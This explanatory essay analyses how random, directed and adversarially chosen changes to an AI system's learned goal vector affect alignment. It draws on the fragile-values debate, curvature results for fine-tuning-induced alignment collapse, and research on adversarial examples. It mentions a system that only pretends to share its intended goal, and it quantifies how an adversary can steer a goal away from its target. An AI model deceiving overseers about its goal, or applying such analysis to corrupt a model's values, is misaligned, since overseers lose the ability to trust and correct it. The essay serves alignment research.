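# Random and worst-case changes to an AI system's learned goals

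## What a learned goal is and what it means to disturb one

An AI system's learned goal is whatever the system has come to pursue as a result of its training. This seldom matches exactly what its designers wanted, because developers train on a finite set of examples, the people who rate a model's answers make mistakes, and later rounds of training shift what earlier rounds put in place. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have argued since at least 2009 about how much a small mismatch matters. Part of that argument is whether the cause of the mismatch matters. The cause might be noise, which nudges a goal in no particular direction, a steady bias in the training data, which pushes the goal the same way repeatedly, or someone who chose the error for the harm it does. Errors of equal size can have very different consequences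 depending on their cause, and simple geometry helps to describe how different.

### Goals as lists of numbers

A vector is a list of numbers, and its dimension is how many numbers it has. Suppose a writing assistant scores possible answers on accuracy, speed and flattery, and its designers want those features to have weights of 3, 4 and 0. The list (3, 4, 0) is a vector of dimension three. It can be drawn as an arrow whose length, by Pythagoras's theorem, is the square root of 9 + 16 + 0, which is 5. The same arithmetic works in a billion dimensions, where the arrow can't be drawn.

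A goal vector is a list of numbers that represents what a system pursues, and the target is the goal vector the designers intended. A goal vector's alignment with the target is the cosine of the angle between the two, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. Alignment is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated (at right angles), and −1 when they are opposite. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, and it shouldn't, because tripling every entry leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

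A perturbation is a change added to a vector. Its relative size, written ε, is the length of the change divided by the length of the original vector. Adding (0, 0, 1) to the target gives flattery a small weight in the assistant's goal. This change has length 1, so ε is 0.2, and the alignment falls to about 0.98. The change (0.6, 0.8, 0) also has length 1, but it points in the same direction as the target, so adding it only makes the target longer and the alignment stays at exactly 1. A random perturbation has a direction drawn uniformly from all directions. A worst-case perturbation is the most damaging one of a given size.

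### Weights, activations and value functions

No language model contains a labelled list like the assistant's. Researchers discussing how a system represents its goal may mean its weights, its activations or a value function. A small change in one of these can be a large change in another.

Training adjusts a neural network's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a neural network as layers of connected processing units, with a weight for the strength of each connection. A model with 32 billion weights is a point in a space of 32 billion dimensions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific body of data, moves that point. But distance in this space is a poor guide to behaviour, because reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, can move the point far without changing the model's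 output.

Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, so they differ from one word to the next. Researchers search them for directions that correlate with a trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) looked for an altruism direction in the language model Qwen 2.5-7B. A second model rated responses from 0 to 100 for altruism. The researchers kept pairs in which one response scored at least 50 and the other scored less, then averaged the differences between their activations. This average gives a direction from non-altruistic to altruistic. Adding such a direction to the activations while the model runs perturbs them but does not change the weights. Researchers disagree about whether one direction is enough even for a single behaviour such as refusing requests, as *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) and *There Is More to Refusal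 in Large Language Models* (2026) show.

A value function is more abstract. It is a rule that assigns a number to every possible state of the world. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) write f for humans' value function and g for the AI agent's, and they call g a proxy if it passes some test of resemblance to f. These definitions don't specify where in the machine the numbers are stored, if they are stored at all. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, a value function is itself a vector with one entry per outcome. In Cross and colleagues' example of a small railway junction, the vector has four entries.

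No one can yet extract a model's goal as a single vector in any of these senses. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that the field has no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through grid mazes to a goal square. When a maze contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs. An observer might infer that the model has a goal of collecting keys, but the researchers suspect it carries over an association from games. Its mistakes are ambiguous too. When the researchers decoded the model's picture of the maze from its activations, an average of about 58 percent of its wrong moves were correct for the decoded maze. Behaviour can in principle reveal a goal, but only if several conditions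 hold, including that the agent is a perfect maximizer and that the observer can redesign its surroundings at will. Arghal and colleagues doubt that any language-model agent meets these conditions.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) came closest to finding a readable goal. They gave a coding model tasks with two to four steps and found a trace of the next step, before the model began it, in 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. When they summed the output of those heads into one vector and fed it into a separate run of the same model, that run could describe the coming step in English more than 90 percent of the time, three tokens (word fragments) ahead. Moving the same vector from a Python program into a C++ one triggered the same operation in up to 96 percent of cases.

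However, the vector encodes the next step of a job that the prompt spells out, not a standing aim. The model also seems to work out this sub-goal afresh from the prompt rather than hold on to it. When the researchers swapped the task description that a wider set of 250 heads was reading, the model switched to the other task's next step about 94 percent of the time. A goal vector is therefore an idealization, and applying a theorem about angles to a trained model requires the further claim that something in the model behaves like a vector.

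### The dispute over fragile values

The worry about small errors in goals is older than today's language models. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail. He gave examples in which the future loses its value because a mind lacks one piece of human value, though it has the rest. In the best-known example, the missing piece is boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind seeks the feeling of discovery or love but does not care whether it has discovered or loved anything.

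Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied a decade later by asking how complex and how fragile human values are. She noted that the illustrations come from people trying to write values down and forgetting an item. A system that learns from data makes different kinds of mistakes. She also thought the argument relied on a sudden takeover, after which nobody could correct the AI's goals. If AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on how fast people can correct errors compared with how fast that influence grows.

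Grace made the first objection more precise in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She wrote that Yudkowsky's cases show that value is lost when one of its components is removed entirely, which implies little about smaller changes. A face without a nose no longer looks like a face, but image generators trained on photographs rarely leave off noses. People's values also differ from one another, so some difference from one's own values must be tolerable. Grace conceded that nobody knows how much, and that her case fails if training produces a system that only pretends to share the intended goal, because its real goal could then be anything.

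Whether a missing component is a small error depends on how the error is measured. Setting one entry to zero in a goal vector with 100 equal entries removes that entry completely, but the change to the whole vector has a relative size of only 0.1, and the alignment is still about 0.995. Measured over the whole vector, Yudkowsky's missing boredom is a small perturbation. Grace's "smaller changes" are smaller along one coordinate, which is different from being smaller overall.

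Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who reviewed the debate, thought that both camps were arguing over an incomplete statement. On his account, fragility is how sensitive the worth of the outcome is to a disturbance of the starting point. It is undefined until one specifies which disturbances are allowed and what happens afterwards, which he called the dynamics. The writing assistant shows why the dynamics matter. Suppose it has the perturbed goal (3, 4, 1) and chooses among answers whose features each run from 0 to 1. It picks an answer with the top mark on all three, which is worth 7 to the designers, and nothing is lost. If it can also choose an answer with ten units of flattery and no accuracy or speed, that answer scores 10 under the perturbed goal, against 8 for the good answer. The assistant chooses it, and the designers get 0, although the error in the goal is the same as before.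 Turner himself compared an agent that seeks the single best option with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of options. The two can share a flawed goal and produce quite different futures. Someone who expects one powerful maximizer will therefore call value fragile, and someone who expects many half-aligned systems under supervision will deny it, even if they agree about values.

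John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, held that a measure of distance between goals was missing. Two goals that look close to a person may be far apart in a network's own representation, and goals that look far apart may be close. He deliberately left out the dynamics of particular scenarios so that the answer to which measures of distance make value fragile could be reused, with each scenario supplying its own measure. The measure would probably come from what the AI treats as similar in a sudden takeover, and from what is similarly profitable in a world of competing AI-run firms.

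*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research outline, observes that putting a negative sign in front of a value specification is essentially a one-bit change but yields the worst possible result. The new goal is almost identical to the old one as text, but as a vector its alignment with the old one is −1, the lowest possible. *On the fragility of values* makes a similar distinction, arguing that values are fairly robust once someone has fully specified them as a utility function but fragile while people are still defining them.

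Pressed by Turner, Wentworth restated the problem in a form that both accepted. Value is a function of the state of the world, and the question is when the best reachable state under the altered function is still nearly the best under the original. The dynamics are represented as limits on which states are reachable. Wentworth's toy example is a hilltop that is steep on some sides and nearly flat on others. Little value is lost if the altered goal can move the world only along the flat sides.

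I find neither position complete on its own.

Turner's version needs a way to measure the distance between goals, because "small disturbance" means nothing without one. Wentworth's needs probabilities, because the goals within a given distance of the target can include both harmless errors and ruinous ones. He allowed that one might specify densities, meaning how likely each error is, as well as distances, but neither man said which errors training tends to make.

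### Some small errors and most small errors

The fact that some small error would be disastrous does not imply that most small errors would be. Suppose a recipe is 1,000 characters long and has five places where a single typo could ruin the dish, such as the salt measurement, where "tsp" can become "tbsp". A random typo lands in one of those places about once in 200 times, and even then it may be harmless. Someone who wants to ruin the dish needs only one typo and will choose a harmful one. An autocorrect program that changes every "tsp" to "tbsp" ruins the dish just as surely, without aiming to. This is a directed pressure, a consistent push in one direction for reasons unrelated to doing harm.

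Yudkowsky has compared a goal to a phone number, because dialing nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach someone who is nine-tenths the right person. In this analogy, any wrong digit is fatal. He was more guarded in his 2009 essay, where he wrote that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", only that more than one possible blow would. *Formalizing the fragility of values* takes a middle position. It grants that small changes usually have small effects, and that where a goal has a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function, a slight change in its parameters moves the best outcome only slightly. The paper still expects a non-trivial share of the approximate goals that AI systems would really acquire to end in catastrophe under strong optimization, and a non-trivial share to turn out well.

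Evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for evidence about the other. A proof like Cross and colleagues', that a disastrous proxy exists close to the target, supports the "some" claim. Grace's example of well-formed faces is evidence about the "most" claim. It suggests that typical learning errors are mild, but it cannot rule out a rare serious one.

Which claim a person cares about depends partly on whether they want a forecast, for which the likely errors matter most, or a guarantee, which has to cover the worst ones. In the discussion of Grace's essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah was making a forecast. He pointed out that machine learning handles vision and speech well, where simple hand-written rules would be far too fragile, and predicted that richer data would bring a model's concepts closer to human ones. Wentworth, who wanted a guarantee, replied that nobody could check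 whether a model had learned the human notion of similarity where values are concerned. He said an engineer building the world's largest bridge would not accept the good record of smaller bridges as enough.

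## How far a random change and a chosen change of equal size turn a goal

We can use trigonometry to calculate how much milder a typical error in a goal vector is than the worst error of the same size. In the simplest case, where the goal matches its target exactly, a random change of modest size in a space with very many dimensions spoils the match almost as much as the worst change does. The common claim that random changes in such a space are harmless and chosen ones are ruinous is therefore wrong in this case, though it is right for some other quantities.

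### Why random directions miss

If an arrow of length 1 points in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, the squares of its d entries add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. All directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical entry is about 1/√d, positive or negative. This is true however the axes are oriented, so the arrow's component along any direction fixed before the draw, meaning how far it reaches that way, is also typically about 1/√d. In a plane, that is about 0.71. With d = 10,000 it is 0.01, so the arrow is typically within about a degree of a right angle to the fixed direction. In the space of a model with 32 billion weights, it is about 0.000006.

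The component is also rarely far from these values. In high dimensions, its distribution is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√d. At d = 10,000, only about one draw in 1.7 million has a component above 0.05 or below −0.05.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all exactly at right angles to one another. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) describes how far more directions fit if the angles only need to be close to right angles. Language models seem to store certain concepts along such nearly perpendicular directions, and a random change has only a small component along almost every one of them.

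All this assumes noise that spreads evenly over the directions. Some noise, like the typos in the recipe, instead puts its whole length into a single random entry out of 10,000. The average square of its component along any given axis is the same as before, but 9,999 draws in 10,000 have no component along that axis, and the remaining one lies entirely along it.

### The two formulas

Alignment ignores length, so let the goal have length 1. Call its alignment with the target c and the angle between them θ, so that c is the cosine of θ. Now add a random perturbation of length ε. The goal's component along the target was c, and the perturbation changes it by only about ε/√d, which is negligible when d is large. The goal's length does change. The perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the goal, so by Pythagoras the new length is about √(1 + ε²). Dividing the component by the length gives the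 new alignment:

c / √(1 + ε²).

The noise leaves the part of the goal that points at the target almost untouched, and dilutes it by adding length elsewhere.

For the worst perturbation, picture a ball of radius ε around the tip of the goal arrow. Every goal that a perturbation of length ε or less can produce has its tip in this ball. If ε is below 1, the arrow's starting point lies outside the ball, and the line from there that leans furthest away from the goal just grazes the ball's surface. A grazing line meets the ball's radius at a right angle. This makes a right triangle whose longest side is the goal, with length 1, and whose side opposite the turn has length ε. The sine of the turn is therefore ε, and the turn itself is arcsin ε. An adversary makes it directly away from the target, so the angle grows from θ to

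θ + arcsin ε,

up to a maximum of 180 degrees. At ε = 1 a perturbation can cancel the goal completely. Above 1 the ball contains the starting point, so the perturbed goal can point anywhere, including straight away from the target.

With d = 10,000 the formulas give these values, with the angle to the target in parentheses:

| Alignment before | Relative size ε | After a random perturbation | After the worst perturbation |
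|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0°) | 0.5 | 0.894 (26.6°) | 0.866 (30°) |
| 0.9 (25.8°) | 0.3 | 0.862 (30.5°) | 0.728 (43.3°) |
| 0.5 (60°) | 0.5 | 0.447 (63.4°) | 0 (90°) |
| 1 (0°) | 2 | 0.447 (63.4°) | −1 (180°) |

Individual random draws typically land within 0.01 of the value in the random column.

The slogan fails in the top row, where the goal starts as a perfect match to its target. Noise half as long as the goal turns it by 26.6 degrees, and an adversary's best change of the same length turns it by 30. For smaller changes the two effects are nearly the same. At ε = 0.1, the alignment is 0.99504 after the random change and 0.99499 after the chosen one. Both kinds of change lower the alignment by about ε²/2, and the difference between them is only about ε⁴/2. A goal that points exactly at its target can only turn away from it, and every sideways direction is equally bad, so high dimension gives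 no protection here. It even makes a smaller turn less likely, because a random change in a plane often lies partly along the goal and turns it less.

### When the direction of the change matters

The second row is different because the goal is already 25.8 degrees off. The two perturbations again turn the goal about equally far from where it was, 16.7 degrees for the random one and 17.5 for the worst. But the random turn is sideways to the existing error, while the worst turn adds directly to it. A ship 26 miles north of its port that sails 17 miles east ends up about 31 miles from port, but if it sails 17 miles further north, it ends up 43 miles away. Angles behave in nearly the same way. The alignment after the worst perturbation is c√(1 − ε²) − ε sin θ. The last term is zero for a perfect goal and grows in proportion to ε for any other, which is why the gap between the two perturbations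 appears once the goal has any error.

A chosen change can also repair a goal. One of size 0.3 that turns the second goal towards its target raises the alignment from 0.9 to 0.989, which a random change will practically never do. A random change doesn't make a goal hostile either, because it shrinks every alignment towards zero. Noise of size 0.5 even improves an alignment of −0.5 slightly, to −0.447. Only a chosen change, or one that happens to have a consistent direction, moves an alignment from positive to negative. The bottom row shows the extreme case. Noise twice as long as the goal still leaves an alignment of 0.447, while an adversary can use a change of the same length to subtract the goal twice and so reverse it.

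The gap is much wider for a single fixed linear score, which is a weighted sum of the goal's entries, such as the weight the goal gives to one feature. If the sum's coefficients form a vector of length 1, a random perturbation of length ε in d dimensions changes the score by about ε/√d, while one chosen to point along that vector changes it by the full ε. In 10,000 dimensions, the chosen perturbation changes the score about 100 times as much.

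Two changes can leave a goal equally aligned with the original but affect individual values very differently. Deleting boredom from the earlier goal with 100 equal entries removes that value entirely. A random change of the same size alters each entry by only about 10%, so the mind still cares about everything roughly as much as before. Because the alignment is the same in both cases, detecting the loss of a particular value requires checking the score for that value.

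Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of the √d result for linear classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. They measured robustness to chosen changes by the shortest perturbation of the input that flips the sign, and robustness to noise by the longest random perturbation that keeps the chance of a flip below a set limit. The noise could be longer by a factor proportional to √d. In their setting the input changes and the weights stay fixed, but swapping the two lists of numbers leaves a weighted sum the same, so the arithmetic also applies to a goal vector. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to more than two classes and to semi-random noise. Their bounds are loose for a single random direction, since one draw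 can easily have half or twice the typical component, so √d is only a typical ratio.

### Average curvature and largest curvature

Near a well-trained goal, the effect of a small change is often not proportional to its size. Training lowers a number called the loss, and at the minimum it reaches, a small step of length ε in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by ½λε². The curvature measures how steeply the loss climbs as one moves away from the minimum in that direction.

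There are d perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature, whose contributions to the loss add up. The squared length of a random perturbation of length ε is, on average, split evenly among them, with ε²/d along each, so the loss rises on average by ½ε² times the average curvature. The worst perturbation of the same length lies entirely along the direction with the largest curvature and raises the loss by ½ε² times that curvature.

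If all the curvatures are equal, random and worst-case changes of the same size raise the loss by the same amount, in any number of dimensions. If instead 10 directions out of 10,000 have curvature 100 and the rest have none, the average curvature is 0.1. A random change of length 0.1 then raises the loss by about 0.0005, and the worst one raises it by 0.5, a thousand times as much. If all the curvature were in a single direction, the ratio would be 10,000, the number of dimensions. The ratio for the linear score includes a square root, but this one doesn't because this loss depends on squares.

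In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) derived the average-curvature formula for language models. They define the loss of an aligned skill, such as refusing dangerous requests, as the drop in the log-probability that the model gives to the desired responses. Their theorem also shows that if k out of d directions are sensitive, a random update typically puts about k/d of its squared length into them. With 100 sensitive directions out of 10,000, that is 1 percent of the squared length but 10 percent of the length itself, so the overlap is larger than the count of directions suggests. Springer and colleagues present this as a null model, the behaviour to expect if updates had no structure, and argue that real fine-tuning departs from it. They did find curvature concentrated in few directions in the language models they examined.

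The curvature formulas hold at a minimum of the loss. Away from a minimum, the loss also has a slope. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the slope's effect averages out to zero for random noise, since uphill and downhill steps are equally likely. The slope dominates for the worst-case change, which heads straight uphill. If training has not quite brought a system to a minimum, a chosen change therefore does damage in proportion to ε rather than ε², as it does to a linear score.

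### What "the same size" hides

Every comparison so far has held the length of the perturbation fixed, but programmers usually add noise by giving each entry its own random change of a set size. Noise of size σ per entry has a total length of about σ√d, so it grows with the dimension. Suppose a perfect goal has length 1 and the noise is 0.01 per entry. In 100 dimensions the noise has length 0.1 and the goal's alignment falls to 0.995. In 10,000 dimensions the noise has length 1 and the alignment is 0.71. In a million dimensions the noise is ten times as long as the goal and the alignment is about 0.1. The shift in any one fixed linear score stays at about 0.01 in every case, so someone who watches only that score will not see the alignment fall.

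Mixing the two conventions can even reverse the ranking of random and worst-case changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the same symbol for the size of random noise and the size of the worst perturbation, but it means size per weight for the noise and total size for the worst perturbation. Near a minimum, their random noise does damage equal to half the squared size times the sum of all the curvatures, while the worst perturbation does damage equal to half the squared size times the largest curvature. No curvature is negative at a minimum, so the sum is never smaller than the largest, and noise appears to do at least as much harm as the worst possible change. In the example with 10 steep directions, the sum is 1,000 and the largest is 100, so the noise does ten times the damage, but it is also a hundred times as long.

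Their definitions also adjust for the magnitude of each weight by measuring its change relative to that magnitude. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same, but a change of fixed length to the second layer is then ten times as large relative to its weights. A relative size computed from raw weights therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale, and the adjustment removes this dependence. Even with the adjustment, curvature is not a general measure of quality. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that curvature predicted performance on new data poorly across modern image and text models, and in several cases models at sharper minima did better on data unlike their training data.

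Dividing the length of the noise by the length of the weights avoids the √d problem, since both lengths grow with the number of weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise of 0.005 per weight to language models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. The noise had a length of about 112 in the smallest model and 894 in the largest. If a typical weight were 0.02 in both models (an invented figure), the noise would be 0.25 times as long as the weights in each.

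### Many small steps

Training changes a system in many small steps, and the size of the total change depends on whether the steps point in similar directions. The squared length of the total change is the sum of the steps' squared lengths plus a term for each pair of steps, which is positive if the two point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposing ones. For independent random steps, the pair terms are negative as often as positive and roughly cancel. After 10,000 such steps of length 0.001, the squared length is about 10,000 × 0.000001, or 0.01, so the total change has a length of about 0.1. If all the steps point the same way, its length is 10.

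For a goal that starts with length 1 and perfect alignment, the independent steps leave an alignment of about 0.995. A single direction drawn at random is nearly perpendicular to the goal, and repeating a step in that direction 10,000 times lowers the alignment to about 0.1. The repetition causes this drop even though no one chose the direction. An adversary could only add a better choice of direction.

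If each step includes even a small consistent part, that part eventually outgrows the noise. Suppose the consistent part of each step is 1 percent as long as the noise. The total noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total consistent part grows in proportion to that number, so the two are equally long after 10,000 steps. After a million, the consistent part is ten times as long as the noise. In general, if the consistent part of each step is b times as long as the noise, it catches up after about 1/b² steps. Someone inspecting single steps would probably miss the consistent part, since each step looks random.

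Springer and colleagues point out that if fine-tuning pushes a model steadily into sensitive directions, the distance it moves along them grows in proportion to training time, so the loss grows with the square of the time, and doubling the training quadruples the damage. When the steps are random and independent, the expected loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps. This arithmetic leaves out any force that pulls the goal back, such as continued training on the original examples.

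### From noise to selection

Noise can also acquire a direction because someone keeps the results they like. Suppose a developer draws N random perturbations of length ε and keeps the one that raises a fixed linear score the most. Each try shifts the score by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ε/√d. The chance of exceeding x standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of N tries should lie about where that chance is 1 in N, which is at x = √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The best try therefore shifts the score by about

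ε√(2 ln N / d).

The formula slightly overestimates the shift for moderate N. At d = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, a single random try typically shifts the score by 0.005. The best of 1,000 tries shifts it by about 0.019 and the best of a million by about 0.026, whereas a perturbation aimed directly along the score shifts it by 0.5. To reach even half that shift in a single round of random search, the developer would need a number of tries with more than 500 digits.

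The formula also applies to one perturbation and many unrelated scores, rather than many perturbations and one score. With a million scores and d = 10,000, the score that shifts most will move by about 0.05ε, five times the typical amount. So noise that barely changes any given value can change one of many values noticeably more.

Repeated selection has a much larger effect than a single round. If the developer takes 10,000 steps of length 0.001 and keeps the best of 100 random tries at each step, the gains all lie along the score and add up to a shift of about 0.3. The same number of unselected steps would shift the score by about 0.001. Every perturbation still comes from the same random source, but selection makes their sum point consistently toward whatever the developer was scoring.

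Gan and Isola tried a single round of selection on real language models. They drew up to 5,000 random changes to a model's weights, tested each altered model on a small set of problems, kept the best 50 or fewer, and combined their answers to new problems by vote. The method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods given equal computation. To explain why it worked, they measured the share of random changes that improve a model's performance by at least some margin. The margin matters because half of all random changes slightly improve a linear score. The share rose with model size, and Gan and Isola concluded that large pretrained models are surrounded by a dense "thicket" of specialists. Changes that helped most with one kind of task tended to hurt performance on others.

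The gains are real, but they are weaker evidence about the geometry of weights than they first appear. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced them, then kept the selection and the vote but left the weights unchanged, instead adding a fixed random bias to the model's logits, the scores it computes for each possible next token. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the unaltered 7-billion-weight model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 66.6 percent correctly. Noise in all the weights raised this to 91.7 percent, and noise in the logits alone raised it to 90.7 percent. A plain majority vote over varied answers from the unaltered model, without selection, reached 92.1 percent. For this model and puzzle, variety and voting account for the improvement. Selection mattered more in weaker models, where it removed unreliable voters. Useful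 structure may still exist near the pretrained weights, but it isn't needed to explain the gains. The paper's analysis also indicates that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the logits, so a count of weights can greatly overstate how many separate ways noise can change behaviour.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) connects the success of random search to the width of the regions in weight space where a behaviour improves. The researchers drew 300 random perturbations at several noise levels, kept the 20 that scored best, and tested those on separate problems, because the best of many tries scores well partly by luck. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the search found improved models for 12 of 18 starting models. The researchers also compared 72 model-behaviour pairs, drawn from eight models in which the search had found some improvement. The search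 never succeeded in the quarter of pairs with the narrowest regions, and it succeeded 17 percent of the time in the quarter with the widest. These experiments looked only for improvements, but a narrow region of harmful behaviour would be just as hard to find by chance. Someone who could compute a path to that region could still reach it.

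## Noise between random and worst-case: results from classifiers

Researchers first measured the gap between random and chosen changes using image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "cat" and "truck". In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too faint for people to notice can make an accurate neural network misclassify a picture. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. Random noise of the same length almost never has this effect. These experiments change the classifier's input, a list of pixel values. Results that follow from geometry alone also apply to goal vectors, but others depend on facts about pictures or trained networks that may not be true of goals.

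### Right answers from the wrong feature

In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues illustrated their √d result with an artificial task in which a classifier has to tell whether the one straight line in each picture is vertical or horizontal. The pictures with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can't detect the line's direction, but it can sort every picture correctly by adding up all the pixels, so a faint change in overall brightness flips its answer. For pictures of 50 by 50 pixels (d = 2,500), random noise could be at least 15 times as long as this worst-case change before it flipped more than 1 percent of answers.

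The guaranteed minimum ratio of 15 is lower than 50, the square root of 2,500, because the test allows so few flips. One random draw in 100 has a harmful component more than 2.33 times the typical size, so noise should reach the limit at about 50/2.33, or 21, times the length of the worst change. For images of handwritten 4s and 5s with 784 pixels, the square root is 28, and the same calculation predicts a ratio of 28/2.33, or 12. Fawzi and colleagues measured average lengths of 0.97 for noise and 0.08 for the worst change, which is also a ratio of about 12.

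For pictures of 2 by 2 pixels, the paper also gives a quadratic classifier that responds to the line's direction. Both this classifier and the one that adds up brightness get every picture right, but flipping the quadratic classifier's answer takes a change of length 0.71, about seven times the 0.1 needed for the other. An AI system could likewise score perfectly in training by pursuing something that merely accompanies the intended goal, and its score would not show how small a change could make it fail.

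### An adversary with partial access

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues studied the range between random and worst-case noise. They chose a random m-dimensional subspace of a classifier's d-dimensional input space and looked for the shortest change within it that flips the classifier's answer. This semi-random perturbation ranges from a change along a single random direction when m = 1 to the overall worst case when m = d. They proved that if the boundary between classes is flat, the semi-random change must be about √(d/m) times as long as the worst-case change.

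The reason is that a random subspace contains only about √(m/d) of the length of an arrow pointing straight at the boundary. Moving one unit in the best available direction therefore brings the input only √(m/d) closer, and the trip has to be √(d/m) times as long. With d = 10,000:

| Dimensions the adversary can use (m) | Share of all dimensions | Length needed, relative to the overall worst change |
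|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 percent | about 100 times |
| 100 | 1 percent | about 10 times |
| 10,000 | 100 percent | 1 |

An adversary with access to only 1 percent of the dimensions needs a change 10 times as long as the worst-case change. That figure is fairly dependable, since most random subspaces of 100 dimensions give a value between 9 and 11. The figure for a single direction varies much more, and about half of all directions require a change more than 150 times as long as the worst-case change.

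The same geometry applies to a goal vector. For the earlier goal with an alignment of 0.9, a perturbation of size 0.3 lowers the alignment to 0.862 if it is random and to 0.728 if it is the worst possible. An adversary limited to 100 random dimensions out of 10,000 can lower it to about 0.849. So an adversary who can change only 1 percent of the dimensions can still do about 10 percent of the damage that the worst perturbation adds beyond a random one.

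The factor of 10 depends on measuring a change by its total length. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked a standard photograph classifier within random m-dimensional subspaces of its input space, which has d = 150,528 dimensions. When they limited the total length, the attack's success depended on that length times √(m/d), as the theorem predicts. When they instead capped the change to each pixel, success depended on the cap times m/d, so an attacker with 1 percent of the pixels needs a cap 100 times as high as an attacker with all of them. Under a cap, an attacker who loses access to a pixel can't compensate by changing the others more.

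Godfrey and colleagues also note that attackers can probably do better in specially chosen subspaces than in random ones. This matters for goals because someone who can alter 1 percent of a system's weights may have picked that 1 percent for its influence.

### When the boundary bends

A semi-random change covers a long distance, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary, so even a gentle bend in the boundary can affect whether the change crosses it. Suppose the boundary is at distance r at its nearest point and curves like a sphere of radius R. Over a sideways distance L, the boundary shifts by about L²/(2R). Since L² is about (d/m)r², this shift is small compared with r only if R is much larger than (d/m)r. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues for curved boundaries requires R to be at least 5(d/m)r, or 500r for 100 dimensions out of 10,000.

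The networks they tested behaved as if their boundaries were that flat. There were three, of different sizes, tested on handwritten digits, small colour pictures and photographs. In subspaces with as few as 1 percent of the dimensions, the length of the change needed to flip an answer averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. They did not measure the curvature directly, which is hard in so many dimensions, but two-dimensional slices showed nearly straight boundaries except at corners where two of them met.

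The rule fails when the boundary wraps around the input. From the centre of a sphere, the surface is equally far away in every direction, so random noise is as dangerous as a worst-case change. A goal that matches its target exactly is in much the same position, as the earlier formulas showed. For a goal already close to the limit of acceptable alignment, the boundary is more like a flat wall, and the large gap between random and worst-case changes returns. Nobody knows what shape the boundary of acceptable goals has for a real system.

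### What a rare error implies about the nearest one

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task whose geometry they knew exactly. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained a network to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new random ones. A guided search still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

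They proved that any classifier for this task must have errors this close to typical points unless its errors are extremely rare. Errors are as far as possible from typical points when they form a cap around one pole. In three dimensions, a cap with 1 percent of the surface ends about 78 degrees short of the equator. In 500 dimensions, nearly all the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap with 1 percent of it ends only about 6 degrees short, and the average point is about 0.1 from an error. Even with an error rate of one in 10 million, the average distance is at most about 0.23.

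A simpler network in the same study is closer to a goal vector. Its answer depended on 500 coefficients, and perfect accuracy required all of them to be between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points, because the effects of the wrong coefficients cancelled out on a typical point. Gilmer and colleagues also started the network with perfect coefficients and trained it further. Because training rewarded only a lower average loss, the worst-case loss rose as the average fell, even with no one attacking the network. Within 1,000 steps, a search could find errors again.

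The theorem does not extend to all data, because real pictures are not spread evenly over a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1 percent of the pictures, yet the average distance from a picture to the nearest error is 6.6. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7 percent and an average distance of only 1.3, so its errors were much closer than they had to be at that error rate.

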